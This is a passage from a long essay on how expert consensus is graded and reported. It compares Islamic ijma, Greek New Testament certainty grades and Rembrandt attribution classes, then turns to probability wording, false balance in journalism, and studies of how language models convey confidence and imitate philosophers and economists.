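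Muslim jurists disagreed about whose agreement mattered. The most common view, according to Islam.wiki, requires all the qualified jurists of one generation to agree. Another counts only the Companions, the Muslims who had known Muhammad. Jurists of the Maliki school gave special weight to the scholars of Medina, where Muhammad had lived. Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century jurist in Muslim Spain, rejected this. According to *Ibn Hazm's Concept of Ijma'* (2012), he replied that Medina had bad people like any other city, and asked where its good people got a privilege that good people elsewhere lacked.

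Jurists also disagreed about whether silence counts as agreement. Many in the Hanafi school thought that if one jurist announced a ruling and the others heard of it but didn't object, they had agreed. Later writers credit al-Shafi'i, the founder of another school, with the maxim that nobody should attribute a statement to a silent person. Someone may keep quiet out of fear, or because they are still thinking.

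A traditional story about the caliph Umar shows how counting silence as assent can lead to recording a consensus that doesn't exist. A woman had died leaving a husband, who was due half her estate, and two sisters, who were together due two-thirds. Since that adds up to seven-sixths, Umar reduced the shares in proportion, to three-sevenths and four-sevenths. Ibn Abbas, a Companion, said nothing at the time. After Umar's death he said that he disagreed and had been too much in awe of Umar to say so.

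Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who died in 855, gave the best-known warning about claiming consensus. His son reported him as saying that anyone who claims a consensus is lying, because people may have disagreed without the speaker hearing of it. Ahmad said the speaker should instead say, "We know of no disagreement." He sometimes appealed to consensus himself, so many of his followers thought he was warning against careless claims, not rejecting the idea of consensus. His wording is more honest because it reports only what the speaker has found, and it lets a listener ask how hard the speaker looked.

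In *Maratib al-Ijma*, Ibn Hazm tries to list every ruling on which Muslims truly agreed. He says the agreement of Medina or Kufa is not true consensus, and neither is the view of a single Companion whom nobody is known to have contradicted. He observes that jurists who call these things consensus ignore them when it suits their own rulings. They also don't treat their opponents as unbelievers, though he thinks a true consensus would require it.

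Ibn Hazm sometimes worded an entry so that dissenters could accept it. One entry is that Muslims must fight for their ruler against a rebel if the ruler is just and descended from Ali, Muhammad's son-in-law. Ibn Hazm included this limit because the Zaydis, a Shia group, accepted no other rulers. He thought they were wrong, but says he had to include it to describe what everyone agreed on. A pollster could do the same with Ephesians, since scholars who disagree about its author might all accept that it uses ideas found in Paul's undisputed letters.

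Ibn Taymiyyah, who died in 1328, checked the catalogue and objected in a written critique that many entries fell far short of Ibn Hazm's own standard, that some had well-known opponents, and that Ibn Hazm himself rejected a few. In one entry, Ibn Hazm claimed agreement that God existed alone before he created everything else, and that whoever denies this is an unbeliever. Ibn Taymiyyah replied that the wording came from neither the Qur'an nor a reliable report of Muhammad's words, and he was even more surprised by the claim that everyone condemned those who disputed it.

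Looking for known dissenters is a good way to check a claim of unanimity, because one qualified dissenter refutes it. It is less useful for checking a claim that "most scholars think" something, because a critic who finds ten dissenters still needs to know how many scholars there are.

### Letter grades for the Greek New Testament

The original manuscripts of the New Testament are lost, and the surviving handwritten copies differ in thousands of places, so editors have to choose a wording for each place. The United Bible Societies' edition, first published in 1966, is mainly for translators, who need to know which choices are doubtful. Its editors therefore grade the certainty of each important choice from A to D.

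*The Greek New Testament* (Aland, Aland and colleagues, 2014) reprints the preface in which the first committee described its work. The members compared earlier editions, gathered data on several thousand sets of variants, decided on a text and estimated how certain each choice was. Bruce Metzger, one of the members, later published a commentary that explains the choices, sometimes with a signed note from members who disagreed. Hugh Houghton, a member of the present committee, says in Deutsche Bibelgesellschaft's *Ten Questions for Hugh Houghton* that earlier committees often voted, but his own made nearly all its decisions by consensus.

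The committee redefined the grades for the fourth edition in 1993:

| Grade | First to third editions | Fourth edition |
|---|---|---|
| A | The text is virtually certain | The text is certain |
| B | There is some degree of doubt | The text is almost certain |
| C | There is considerable doubt | The committee had difficulty deciding |
| D | There is a very high degree of doubt | The committee had great difficulty deciding |

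Under the new definitions, the grades C and D describe how hard the committee found the decision more than how certain the text is. A committee could agree without difficulty on a wrong reading, or struggle over a well-supported one.

Clarke (1997), in *Textual Optimism*, compared the editions and found widespread "grade inflation" in the fourth, with more As and Bs and fewer Cs and Ds. The editors had reconsidered the grades for all 1,438 sets of variants in that edition but left the text unchanged. In one striking case, Romans 5:1, Paul writes either "we have peace with God" or "let us have peace with God", depending on one Greek vowel. The grade for the first reading rose from C to A, even though the committee acknowledged in its commentary that the second has much better manuscript support. It reported that a majority of members preferred the first because it suited Paul's argument.

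William Petersen, a reviewer, objected that nobody could compare the grades because their definitions had changed. Clarke replied that the definitions had become stricter. An A had meant "virtually certain" and now meant "certain", so the same evidence should have earned fewer As, yet many variants received higher grades. This answers Petersen well, but it doesn't show that the editors had become overconfident. They had removed many minor variants and added others, which would change the totals. They had also rechecked much of the evidence from manuscripts and early translations, so it is too strong to say that the grades had no new basis. Neither point explains Romans 5:1, and Clarke's basic complaint is that the editors didn't justify the changes. Without an explanation for each change, a reader can't tell whether the evidence had improved or the committee had become more generous.

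The latest edition, the sixth, has a different problem because its grades record how far one group of editors trusts choices that another group made, in many cases 50 years earlier. According to Gurry (2026), in *The Greek New Testament, 6th Revised Edition*, a new committee reassigned all the grades, while admitting to misgivings about the whole system, but made no new decisions about the text. It adopted the choices of a larger scholarly edition in Mark, Acts, Revelation and seven short letters, and kept the 1975 text elsewhere.

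The new committee gave 269 As, 447 Bs, 235 Cs and 17 Ds, so about 74% of the graded choices are A or B. It also marked 48 places where the larger edition's editors had left the choice open. The larger edition has 371 such places in the books it covers, but the committee included only about one in eight because most make little difference to a translation. Specialists are therefore undecided in more places than the 48 marked for translators.

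### Three classes of Rembrandt

In 1956 Bob Haak, an assistant at the Rijksmuseum, was preparing an exhibition of Rembrandt's paintings and thought they were too varied to be by one artist. His doubts led to the Rembrandt Research Project, which began in 1968. Its members travelled in pairs to examine paintings around the world. Their first three catalogues, published between 1982 and 1989, sorted the paintings up to 1642 into three classes. Class A was for paintings by Rembrandt, C for paintings the team could not accept as his, and B for those it could neither accept nor reject.

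The team had expected laboratory tests to expose many later imitations, but the tests found hardly any (van de Wetering 2005, *A Corpus of Rembrandt Paintings IV*). Tree rings showed that the wooden panels were old enough, and some doubtful paintings were on wood from the same tree as accepted ones. Most of the doubtful works probably came from Rembrandt's own workshop, where pupils learned to paint like him. The team therefore had to rely mostly on its members' eye for his style.

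The members often agreed, and took this as a sign that they were right. Ernst van de Wetering, who joined as an assistant and later led the project, came to think that group dynamics had contributed to the agreement. Some members also explained away evidence that conflicted with their idea of Rembrandt's style. A seventeenth-century print of the *Laughing Soldier* names Rembrandt as its inventor, but most of the team still rejected the painting. After repeated arguments, the team compromised on class B, which a reader would have taken to mean that all the members were unsure.

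Van de Wetering explains in *Connoisseurship and Rembrandt's Paintings* (2008) that he had minority opinions printed in some entries, usually when he feared the team was rejecting a genuine work. He says later research proved him right in several cases. Technical evidence supports some of these reversals, but he was running the project by then, so his later verdicts aren't independent confirmation.

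One self-portrait shows how much a painting's class could matter. The 1989 catalogue put it in class C and criticised its clumsy structure and weak modelling. In 2005 van de Wetering relabelled it "Rembrandt workshop (or Rembrandt?)", and in 2014 "Rembrandt (and workshop?)". Schwartz (2016), in *On Rembrandtness*, reports that when the owner died, Sotheby's told her daughters the painting would fetch about £20,000. Neither daughter kept it, and it went to the National Trust, a British conservation charity. By 2014 its estimated value was £30 million. Schwartz infers that Sotheby's had relied on the 1989 verdict, although the project had already softened that verdict. He also complains that van de Wetering never explained why the earlier criticisms no longer applied.

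The self-portrait was one of many such cases. The Burlington Magazine's *The Rembrandt Research Project and its denouement* (2015) counts 44 works that were rejected in the first three catalogues and restored to Rembrandt in the last one (2014). The original team had accepted 146.

The project's four older members left in 1993, partly because of disagreements about how certain their judgements could be. Van de Wetering abandoned the classes in the next catalogue, in 2005, mainly because the attribution of many paintings could not be settled beyond dispute. Only 5% of entries were in class B, and he thought it should perhaps have been the largest class. He believed the team had unknowingly kept it small because people wanted clear answers about what a painting was and what it was worth. The classes also allowed for only one author per picture, so a single letter could not describe a painting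 that Rembrandt had designed and a pupil had carried out, or one that several people had worked on.

The later catalogues, which don't use the classes, discuss accepted and doubtful paintings together and describe the doubts in prose. This gives readers more information, but it didn't end the disputes. The Burlington Magazine's reviewer welcomed having one expert decide instead of five who might fall into groupthink. Schwartz notes that other scholars have challenged many of van de Wetering's new attributions, but that his opinion is still treated as definitive.

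### How the four systems compare

| System | What it grades | Who decides | Is dissent visible? | Are there recorded reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theological notes | A doctrine's standing, by authority, agreement and argument together | Popes and councils at the top, individual theologians below | Sometimes, in the textbook's discussion | Usually |
| Consensus in Islamic law | Whether all the relevant jurists accept a ruling | Individual jurists | When a critic names the opponents | In legal treatises, but rarely in Ibn Hazm's list |
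| Greek New Testament grades | The editors' certainty about a choice of wording | A committee | Only in some notes in the commentary | In the commentary, though not for each change of grade |
| Rembrandt classes | Whether Rembrandt painted a picture | A team of five | In a few minority opinions | At length, though not for every reversal |

The climate panel rates evidence and agreement separately, but none of these four grading systems does. A C in the Greek New Testament, like a grey from the Jesus Seminar, can hide a split between editors who are each sure of a different reading. The Seminar at least published its votes, and the New Testament committee could do the same where it still votes.

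In three of the systems, labels also had serious consequences. A Catholic who denied a dogma was a heretic, Ibn Hazm thought that anyone who rejected a true consensus was an unbeliever, and a class C label could cost a painting's owner a fortune. Such consequences make labels a less reliable report of what experts think, because they give dissenters a reason to keep quiet and graders a reason to avoid saying "we don't know".

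The reasons recorded for a grade remain useful after the grade changes. Schwartz could challenge the new verdict on the self-portrait because the 1989 entry listed the team's objections one by one, including one about the arms beneath the cloak. If the team had published only the letter C, readers would have known that the experts had changed their minds, but not which of their observations still needed an answer.

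## What an answer should say and how readers take it

A writer who knows exactly how far experts agree can still mislead readers, because readers attach different numbers to the same word, and a comment from one dissenter can weaken the effect of a percentage printed beside it. Anyone who reports expert opinion has to allow for this, including companies that train language models to report it.

### One word, many numbers

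In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent was on the board that had approved the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members and found that, although they had agreed on the wording, each had had different odds in mind, from 20–80 to 80–20. Scholars on a committee could likewise agree to write "most historians think" while each meaning a different proportion of historians.

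Kent and a colleague drew up a scale to prevent this. Their first version had eleven phrases, but the evidence was rarely good enough for such fine distinctions, so they cut it to five. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin of between 5 and 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent calls "poets", resisted the scale. He admits they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

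In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts about 41 such expressions and 63 policy officers about a shorter list. The analysts largely agreed about some expressions but not others.

| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
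| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Words for amounts conveyed quantities poorly. When asked what range "many" covers, 40% of respondents said that no range applied, and the most common choice was 10 to 1,000. For a "substantial" portion, 36% said the same, and the most common choice was 20–50%. A writer who describes 60% of a field as "a substantial portion" may therefore lead readers to imagine a minority.

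Wark's questionnaire didn't include "most scholars" or "widely accepted". "Widely accepted" is vaguer because it doesn't imply a majority. A view held by a third of ethicists, across many countries and several schools of thought, is widely accepted in one ordinary sense, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that nearly all ethicists hold it.

Readers misjudge the UN climate panel's probability words even though the panel publishes definitions of them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The panel defines "very likely" as at least 90%, but according to Fordham University, the vast majority took it to mean around 70%. Printing the numerical range beside the word helped, and it doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words.

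Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with the figures in front of them, only about 40% of people gave percentages that matched the panel's definitions. Budescu says this is because some readers can't fully set aside their own opinion of how likely the event is. Budescu (2016) also recommended that the panel let authors print a narrower range than the default when the data justify it, for example "likely (65%–75%)".

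Readers may interpret claims about experts to fit their own views. Told that most scholars doubt Paul wrote Ephesians, a reader who is sure he did might take "most" to mean barely more than half, while one who is sure he didn't might take it to mean 95%. A number leaves less room for this, and a writer who has a survey can give the actual count instead of a range. But a reader who learns that 73% of historians blame a grain tax for a revolt may conclude that there is a 73% chance the tax caused it. The sentence should therefore say what the percentage counts, as in "73% of the historians who replied".

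### One comment from each side

Journalists often quote one expert from each side of a dispute. Media critics have long advised them to also say where most experts stand, so that readers can discount the dissenter. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether this works when readers see exactly how the experts are divided.

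In Koehler's first study, which was about films, participants saw how many professional critics had given an unnamed film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Some also read an extract from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and Koehler told them that he had picked the extracts for that reason. In all three versions of the study, people who read the extracts distinguished less sharply between acclaimed films and middling ones. The difference was small. Their estimates for the acclaimed films were about two to five points lower than those of people who saw only the count.

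Their general impression of the critics changed much more. In the third version, Koehler asked afterwards how far the critics had agreed with one another. On a scale where higher numbers mean more agreement, the average rating was 3.6 among people who had seen only the counts, 2.5 among those who had also read conflicting extracts, and 4.5 among people who had read two typical reviews of each film.

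The statements in Koehler's second experiment are closer to the questions that people ask language models. Each of the 393 participants read one economic statement and saw what percentage of a panel of leading American economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Most of the panel took the same side on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a tax on carbon would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

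Some participants also read a one- or two-sentence comment from an economist on each side. The comments made the economists seem less united on the lopsided statements but hardly changed people's impression of the divided ones. They also made people less willing to say that the economists agreed enough on the lopsided statements to guide government policy. Putting the percentages before the comments instead of after them made no detectable difference, so a writer can't solve the problem that way. The order of the comments did matter for one question, as people were more willing to base policy on the panel's opinion if the supporter's comment came first (an average of 3.25 out of 5) than if the opponent's did (2.87).

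Koehler also asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, and this was the only measure on which the effect could have been due to chance. Perhaps readers can repeat a percentage correctly and still feel that the experts disagree with one another.

Research publicised by Northwestern University seems more encouraging. *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* (Northwestern University, 2022) describes a study in which presenting both sides in climate coverage could lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus, but a statement emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight that readers gave to the dissenters. This is compatible with Koehler's results, because stating the consensus can reduce the effect of a dissenting comment without removing it, and Koehler's comparison was with readers who had seen no comments.

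Koehler offers several explanations. Readers may fail to discount a comment that he chose because it was unusual, two opposing comments may suggest that experts are evenly divided, or conflict may make people unsure. He didn't test which is right. He also avoided topics on which people have strong opinions, such as abortion or the authorship of the Bible. Those might produce different results, since a committed reader can dismiss an expert from the other side.

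These results aren't a good reason to leave minority arguments out of answers about ethics. A newspaper reader can accept that vaccines don't cause autism without hearing the case that they do, because scientists have tested the claim. In ethics, the arguments are most of the evidence, so a reader who never sees the minority's case can't judge whether the majority has answered it. Quoting both sides seems to do little harm when experts are evenly split. If one side has a majority, a writer can put its argument first and give it more room. Koehler suggests an experiment in which the number of comments on each side matches the division of experts, which would show whether giving the majority more room helps.

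### How sure a model sounds

People who ask a language model a question see its words but not the probabilities it calculates for different answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those probabilities with readers' impressions. Across its two main experiments, 301 people in the US read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice exam questions and short trivia questions, then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

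When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the models' hidden probabilities were higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the correct one only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the exam questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much. They also could do little to correct the models' mistakes. In 82% of cases they chose the model's answer as their own, and when they overrode it, they were right less often than the model was on the same questions.

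In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the explanations' length. Readers responded strongly to these phrases. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the cases where the phrase matched the model's hidden probability, readers judged the answers considerably more accurately. So a model that sounds as sure as it should be can help its readers, at least in deciding when to look something up.

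The models in these experiments were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Newer models may explain their answers differently, but readers probably still respond to length and to phrases like "I am sure".

A bigger difficulty is that every question in the experiments had a known answer. Researchers can check whether a model that says "I am sure" about trivia is usually right. They can't do that for "I am sure that eating meat is wrong", though a survey can confirm or refute "I am fairly sure that most philosophers think eating meat is permissible". A model should therefore make clear whether its confidence is about how experts divide or about the question that divides them. "It is fairly clear that philosophers support X" and "philosophers think X is fairly clear" differ by only a few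 words, and a hurried reader may take either to mean that X is probably true.

### Should a model give its own view?

A model could stop at the division of experts, add the best arguments, or go on to say which side it thinks is right.

If an answer reports only how experts are divided, other people can check every claim in it. A model needs no moral insight to report what share of bioethicists in a survey accepted assisted dying, and the reader is left to decide. But the reader then has only other people's opinions to go on, and may rely on a percentage that is weak evidence because the experts did not judge independently.

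Adding the arguments lets readers see what the majority's view rests on, and disagree with it for a reason. But a model can make one side look foolish by choosing its weakest defence, and few readers would notice. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes that as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective. That test would catch a caricature, but it wouldn't prevent false balance on its own, because a minority of 3% might be happy with an answer that gave it half the space.

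*The AI changed my mind. Should it?* quotes the researcher Jonathan Stray's reply to people who worry that a model which presents arguments will change its users' minds. Stray thinks that better facts and arguments ought to persuade people, and that a news bot which could never persuade anyone would be "dysfunctional". This is a good defence of giving arguments, but it doesn't show that the model should add a verdict.

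One reason for a model to give a verdict is that people who ask a knowledgeable friend, such as a doctor or a priest, about a hard decision often want an opinion as well as a survey of the options. A model that never gives an opinion may still favour a side through its choice of words, and readers can discount an open opinion more easily than a hidden slant. On some questions, withholding a verdict would also mislead readers. For example, describing the arguments about slavery without saying that it was wrong would suggest that the matter was open.

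A model's verdict can reach far more people than a friend's. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, millions of people use ChatGPT every day. A mistaken model gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, many more people than a mistaken priest could mislead in a parish. If enough of them adopt that answer, later surveys of opinion will partly record what the model told them. The verdict also adds little evidence, since the model learned from the same books and articles that the experts wrote and read, and its moral judgement is as hard to check as theirs.

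These considerations favour reporting the division and the best arguments by default. A model can go further where others can check its work, for example by pointing out that an argument is invalid or relies on a false statistic. If a user asks for its opinion on a contested moral question, it could give one briefly and separately, and say that it is not part of the expert count. Where almost no experts disagree, as on slavery, it can simply answer.

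### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked of their models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it a formal framework and says it is partly a target, not a claim that the models already follow it perfectly.

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default on contested questions, especially where political, cultural or ideological viewpoints compete. It aims to help users explore several perspectives rather than give them a single answer. This is close to reporting how experts are divided and what they argue, but ChatGPT could do it without telling users how many experts hold each view.

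*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Model Spec, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, along with a rule that the model should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, and the order in September 2025 was root, system, developer, user and guideline. User-level rules are defaults that a user can change, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay to practise for a debate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a firmer limit by committing not to let anyone use the models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

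In August 2026 OpenAI updated the Model Spec to clarify how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Consensus claims often enter a conversation as such premises, as when a user asks, "Why do ethicists all think it's wrong to eat meat?" In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, philosophers' most common answer was that eating both meat and animal products is permissible. A model that went straight to the arguments for vegetarianism would implicitly overstate the consensus, so it should correct the premise first.

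Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described Claude's approach to politics in statements written in Claude's voice. In them, Claude says that it tries to be objective and fair, explains different perspectives, and avoids strong partisan stances where it believes an issue is complex and "reasonable people can disagree". It also says that it doesn't produce rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views.

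The two companies' statements differ slightly on when a model should present several perspectives. OpenAI's applies wherever viewpoints compete, which could include a dispute between nearly every historian and a few cranks. Anthropic's applies where the disagreement is reasonable, which would exclude the cranks but leaves the model to judge who they are. Neither gives a level of agreement at which a model should stop treating a question as contested. If 80% of experts accept a view and the rest include respected professors, a model following either statement would probably present several perspectives, but the user would still need to know that 80% of experts accept one of them.

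Companies also have to decide whose idea of fairness to use. OpenAI says that about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in its pilot studies, but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Users can judge whether a summary of their own side is fair, but few know how experts are divided, so asking more users wouldn't correct an answer that got the proportions wrong.

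### One question, answered three ways

Suppose someone asks a model whether abortion in the first three months of pregnancy is morally permissible. The first answer overstates the consensus:

> Yes. Ethicists agree that abortion in the first three months is morally permissible, and the debate about the moral status of the fetus is largely over.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 13% of the philosophers who answered this question thought such abortions were impermissible, so "agree" is too strong. The answer also presents ethicists' views as proof that "yes" is correct.

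The second answer has false balance:

> Philosophers are deeply divided over early abortion. Some think it is permissible because a woman has the right to decide what happens to her body. Others think it is wrong because it deprives the fetus of a future.

Both arguments are real and fairly summarized. But a reader would probably guess that the two sides are about equal in size, even though supporters of permissibility outnumbered opponents by six to one.

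A well-proportioned answer takes more words:

> In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 82% of the 1,122 philosophers who answered this question judged first-trimester abortion permissible when there are no special circumstances, and 13% judged it impermissible. More than half of those who took the survey worked in the US, and most of the philosophers invited did not complete it. One argument for the majority view is that an early fetus has no experiences or wishes, so killing it does not wrong it as killing a person would. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that even if a fetus is a person, a woman need not let it use her body. A well-known objection from Don Marquis, which does not depend on religion, is that abortion deprives the fetus of a valuable future like ours. In a survey of scholars who publish in bioethics journals, 60.5% of theists disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of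 atheists. These figures cannot settle who is right.

The first two sentences give the expert population, the share, the date and the source, and the third states who is missing. The answer includes two arguments for the majority's view and one for the main dissent, which may reduce the effect that Koehler found. It describes the moral arguments without rating them, and the sentence about theists and atheists points to a possible selection effect.

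The answer is several times as long as the other two, which is a weakness because the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people would trust it more for its length even if its figures were wrong. Naming the survey lets readers check the figures. For someone who wants a single sentence, the model could write, "In a 2020 survey, 82% of the 1,122 philosophers who answered judged early abortion permissible and 13% judged it impermissible." That leaves out the arguments but is still much better than "ethicists agree" or "philosophers are divided".

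### When there is no survey to cite

Writers will often look for a survey and find none, and they should say so. "I know of no survey" is safer than "no survey exists" because a search can miss things. Ahmad ibn Hanbal preferred "we know of no disagreement" to a claim of consensus for the same reason.

A writer may still have something to report, such as a society's vote or one expert's impression of the field, and can include it if the answer says plainly what it is. A writer who has neither should avoid "most" and "consensus", and take the same care with "divided" and "controversial", which also suggest how many experts are on each side.

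For example, a user might ask whether it is wrong for museums to display mummified bodies. A model that had found no count could write:

> I know of no survey of ethicists on this, so I can't say which view is more common. Critics argue that the dead person never consented and that putting a body in a display case treats it as an object. Defenders argue that a respectful display teaches visitors about people they would otherwise never think about. I have given one argument for each side, but that doesn't mean experts are evenly split.

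The last sentence is useful because two opposing comments affected the impression of Koehler's participants even when they could see the true percentages, and a reader of this answer has no percentages.

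## How language models report expert opinion

Researchers have rarely asked language models to estimate what share of experts hold each view and then scored the estimates. They have mostly asked models for their own views, or told them to answer as a particular expert would. A model could do badly on both kinds of test and still correctly report that about two-thirds of philosophers are atheists, so these tests give only indirect evidence of how accurately models describe expert agreement. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

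### Models that imitate philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models answer the 2020 PhilPapers Survey in the role of 277 real philosophers. Each prompt gave one philosopher's university, doctorate, specialities and interests, taken from a public PhilPeople profile. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama with extra training on philosophers' answers.

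Shi and Haupt converted each answer to a number from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured how much the answers to each question varied. The average variance was 0.062 for the humans, 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' 0.026 to 0.043. A typical human answer was about a quarter of the scale away from the average, compared with between a sixth and a fifth for a typical model answer.

The human figure may be too high. The philosophers' profiles had answers to only 19% of the questions, and many people who skip a question probably have no strong view on it. Their answers would have been near the middle of the scale, lowering the variance.

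The models' figures are low partly because of how the test works. Shi and Haupt took one answer per philosopher and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer. If a model had learned that 62% of philosophers support moral realism, but nothing in the profiles showed which ones, its most probable answer for every profile would be realism. All 277 imitations would then be realists, even though the model had learned the correct split.

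Best guesses can also exaggerate the differences between specialists and everyone else. In 2020, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. A model that always made the best guess would label every specialist a theist and everyone else an atheist. GPT-5.1 came close to this, with a correlation of 0.88 between specialising in religion and supporting theism. If the answers are yes or no, a split of 78% to 17% can't produce a correlation above about 0.61, whatever share of philosophers are specialists. GPT-5.1's correlation would then be too high, although Shi and Haupt say that it accurately reflects a strong human pattern.

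Some of the models' other errors look more like stereotypes. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to favour Aristotle's account of practical reason, but in the models' answers the gap averaged 69 points. Specialists in the philosophy of biology were not significantly more likely than others to accept the biological view of personal identity, on which you survive as long as your organism does. In the answers from four of the models, they were about 43 points more likely to accept it, perhaps because the word "biology" suggested the answer. Shi and Haupt's own sample had fewer than five specialists in these fields, so the evidence about humans comes mainly from the full survey.

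Shi and Haupt gave Llama extra training on 3,434 examples made from answers to the 2009 survey. The relationships between its answers to different questions became more like those in philosophers' answers, but its answers varied even less, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher.

The models made some of their largest errors in predicting individual philosophers' views on religious questions. Their typical error was 0.45 on arguments for theism, compared with 0.11 on whether other people have minds. The difference is mostly because philosophers disagree about theism and hardly at all about other minds. A model that predicted the true human average for every philosopher would still have had a typical error of about 0.41 on arguments for theism.

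### Close averages and missing extremes

An earlier study, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), seems to contradict these results. It had GPT-3.5-turbo imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had answered a survey on scientific realism. The humans and their imitations rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right).

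The model's average rating for a statement differed from the humans' by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers of science. On "Electrons exist", the gap for physicists was 0.3 points. The largest gap, 24.6 points, was on a statement that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and doesn't reveal an underlying order of nature. The result for philosophers is less impressive because the prompts for philosophers included each one's reported position in the realism debate.

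Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found that the humans' ratings were much more spread out than the imitations'. The standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, was about 15 points larger for human physicists than for their imitations, and 12 points larger for philosophers. The imitations' ratings clustered around the average, while human ratings were spread fairly evenly across the scale or piled up near one end.

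Both studies can therefore be right. If five people rate a statement at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, their average is 50. Five imitations with ratings of 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54 have the same average, but none of those ratings shows strong agreement or disagreement. As with the Jesus Seminar's grey sayings, a model could reproduce every average correctly and still not show that a field has two opposed camps.

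### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

The largest comparison of language models with experts comes from economics. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks panels of leading economists whether they agree with statements about policy. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, collected 45,983 of the panelists' responses to 885 statements from 2011 to 2026. The researchers told 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek to answer as an expert academic economist, responding to the same statements with a short reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The newest models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1.

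| Answer | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | Not offered |

The models almost never chose "strongly agree", but they answered "uncertain" only about half as often as the economists who gave an opinion. Their average confidence was also higher, at 7.47 out of 10 compared with the economists' 5.78. A reader who saw only the word "agree" would have underestimated the models' stated confidence.

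Gürdal and Torul suspect that training suppressed the extreme answers. They compared the models' written reasons with sample reasons for each of the five answers, and found that 22% of the probability went to "strongly agree". But by this measure the models matched the economists' most common answer 29% to 38% of the time, compared with 45% to 65% for their stated answers. The method may therefore have added extreme answers as well as uncovering suppressed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the sample reasons.

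The models did worst where the economists were divided, which is partly a matter of arithmetic. If 40% of a panel agree, 30% are uncertain and 30% disagree, even a randomly chosen panel member has only a 40% chance of giving the most common answer. Over all the questions, the economists gave the most common answer 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better than that. The models' apparent decline on more recent questions disappeared once Gürdal and Torul allowed for how far the economists disagreed.

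The same number of models also had a smaller calibration error than the economists, meaning a smaller gap between their stated confidence and how often they gave the most common answer. An economist who confidently rejects the majority view counts as badly calibrated on this measure, even if later evidence proves them right, so a smaller error doesn't mean the models are better judges of economics.

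Some models became less confident when experts disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most on divisive questions, while Grok 4.1's confidence hardly changed. This suggests that some models have information about how divided experts are, but a user can't tell from a confidence of six out of ten what share of economists agree.

Results for economics are only a rough guide to history or ethics, because economists can test many of their claims with data, such as whether a tariff raised prices. Polls of economists also appear regularly online. Gürdal and Torul used a single prompt, so different wording might have changed the figures.

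### Medical dilemmas that divide doctors

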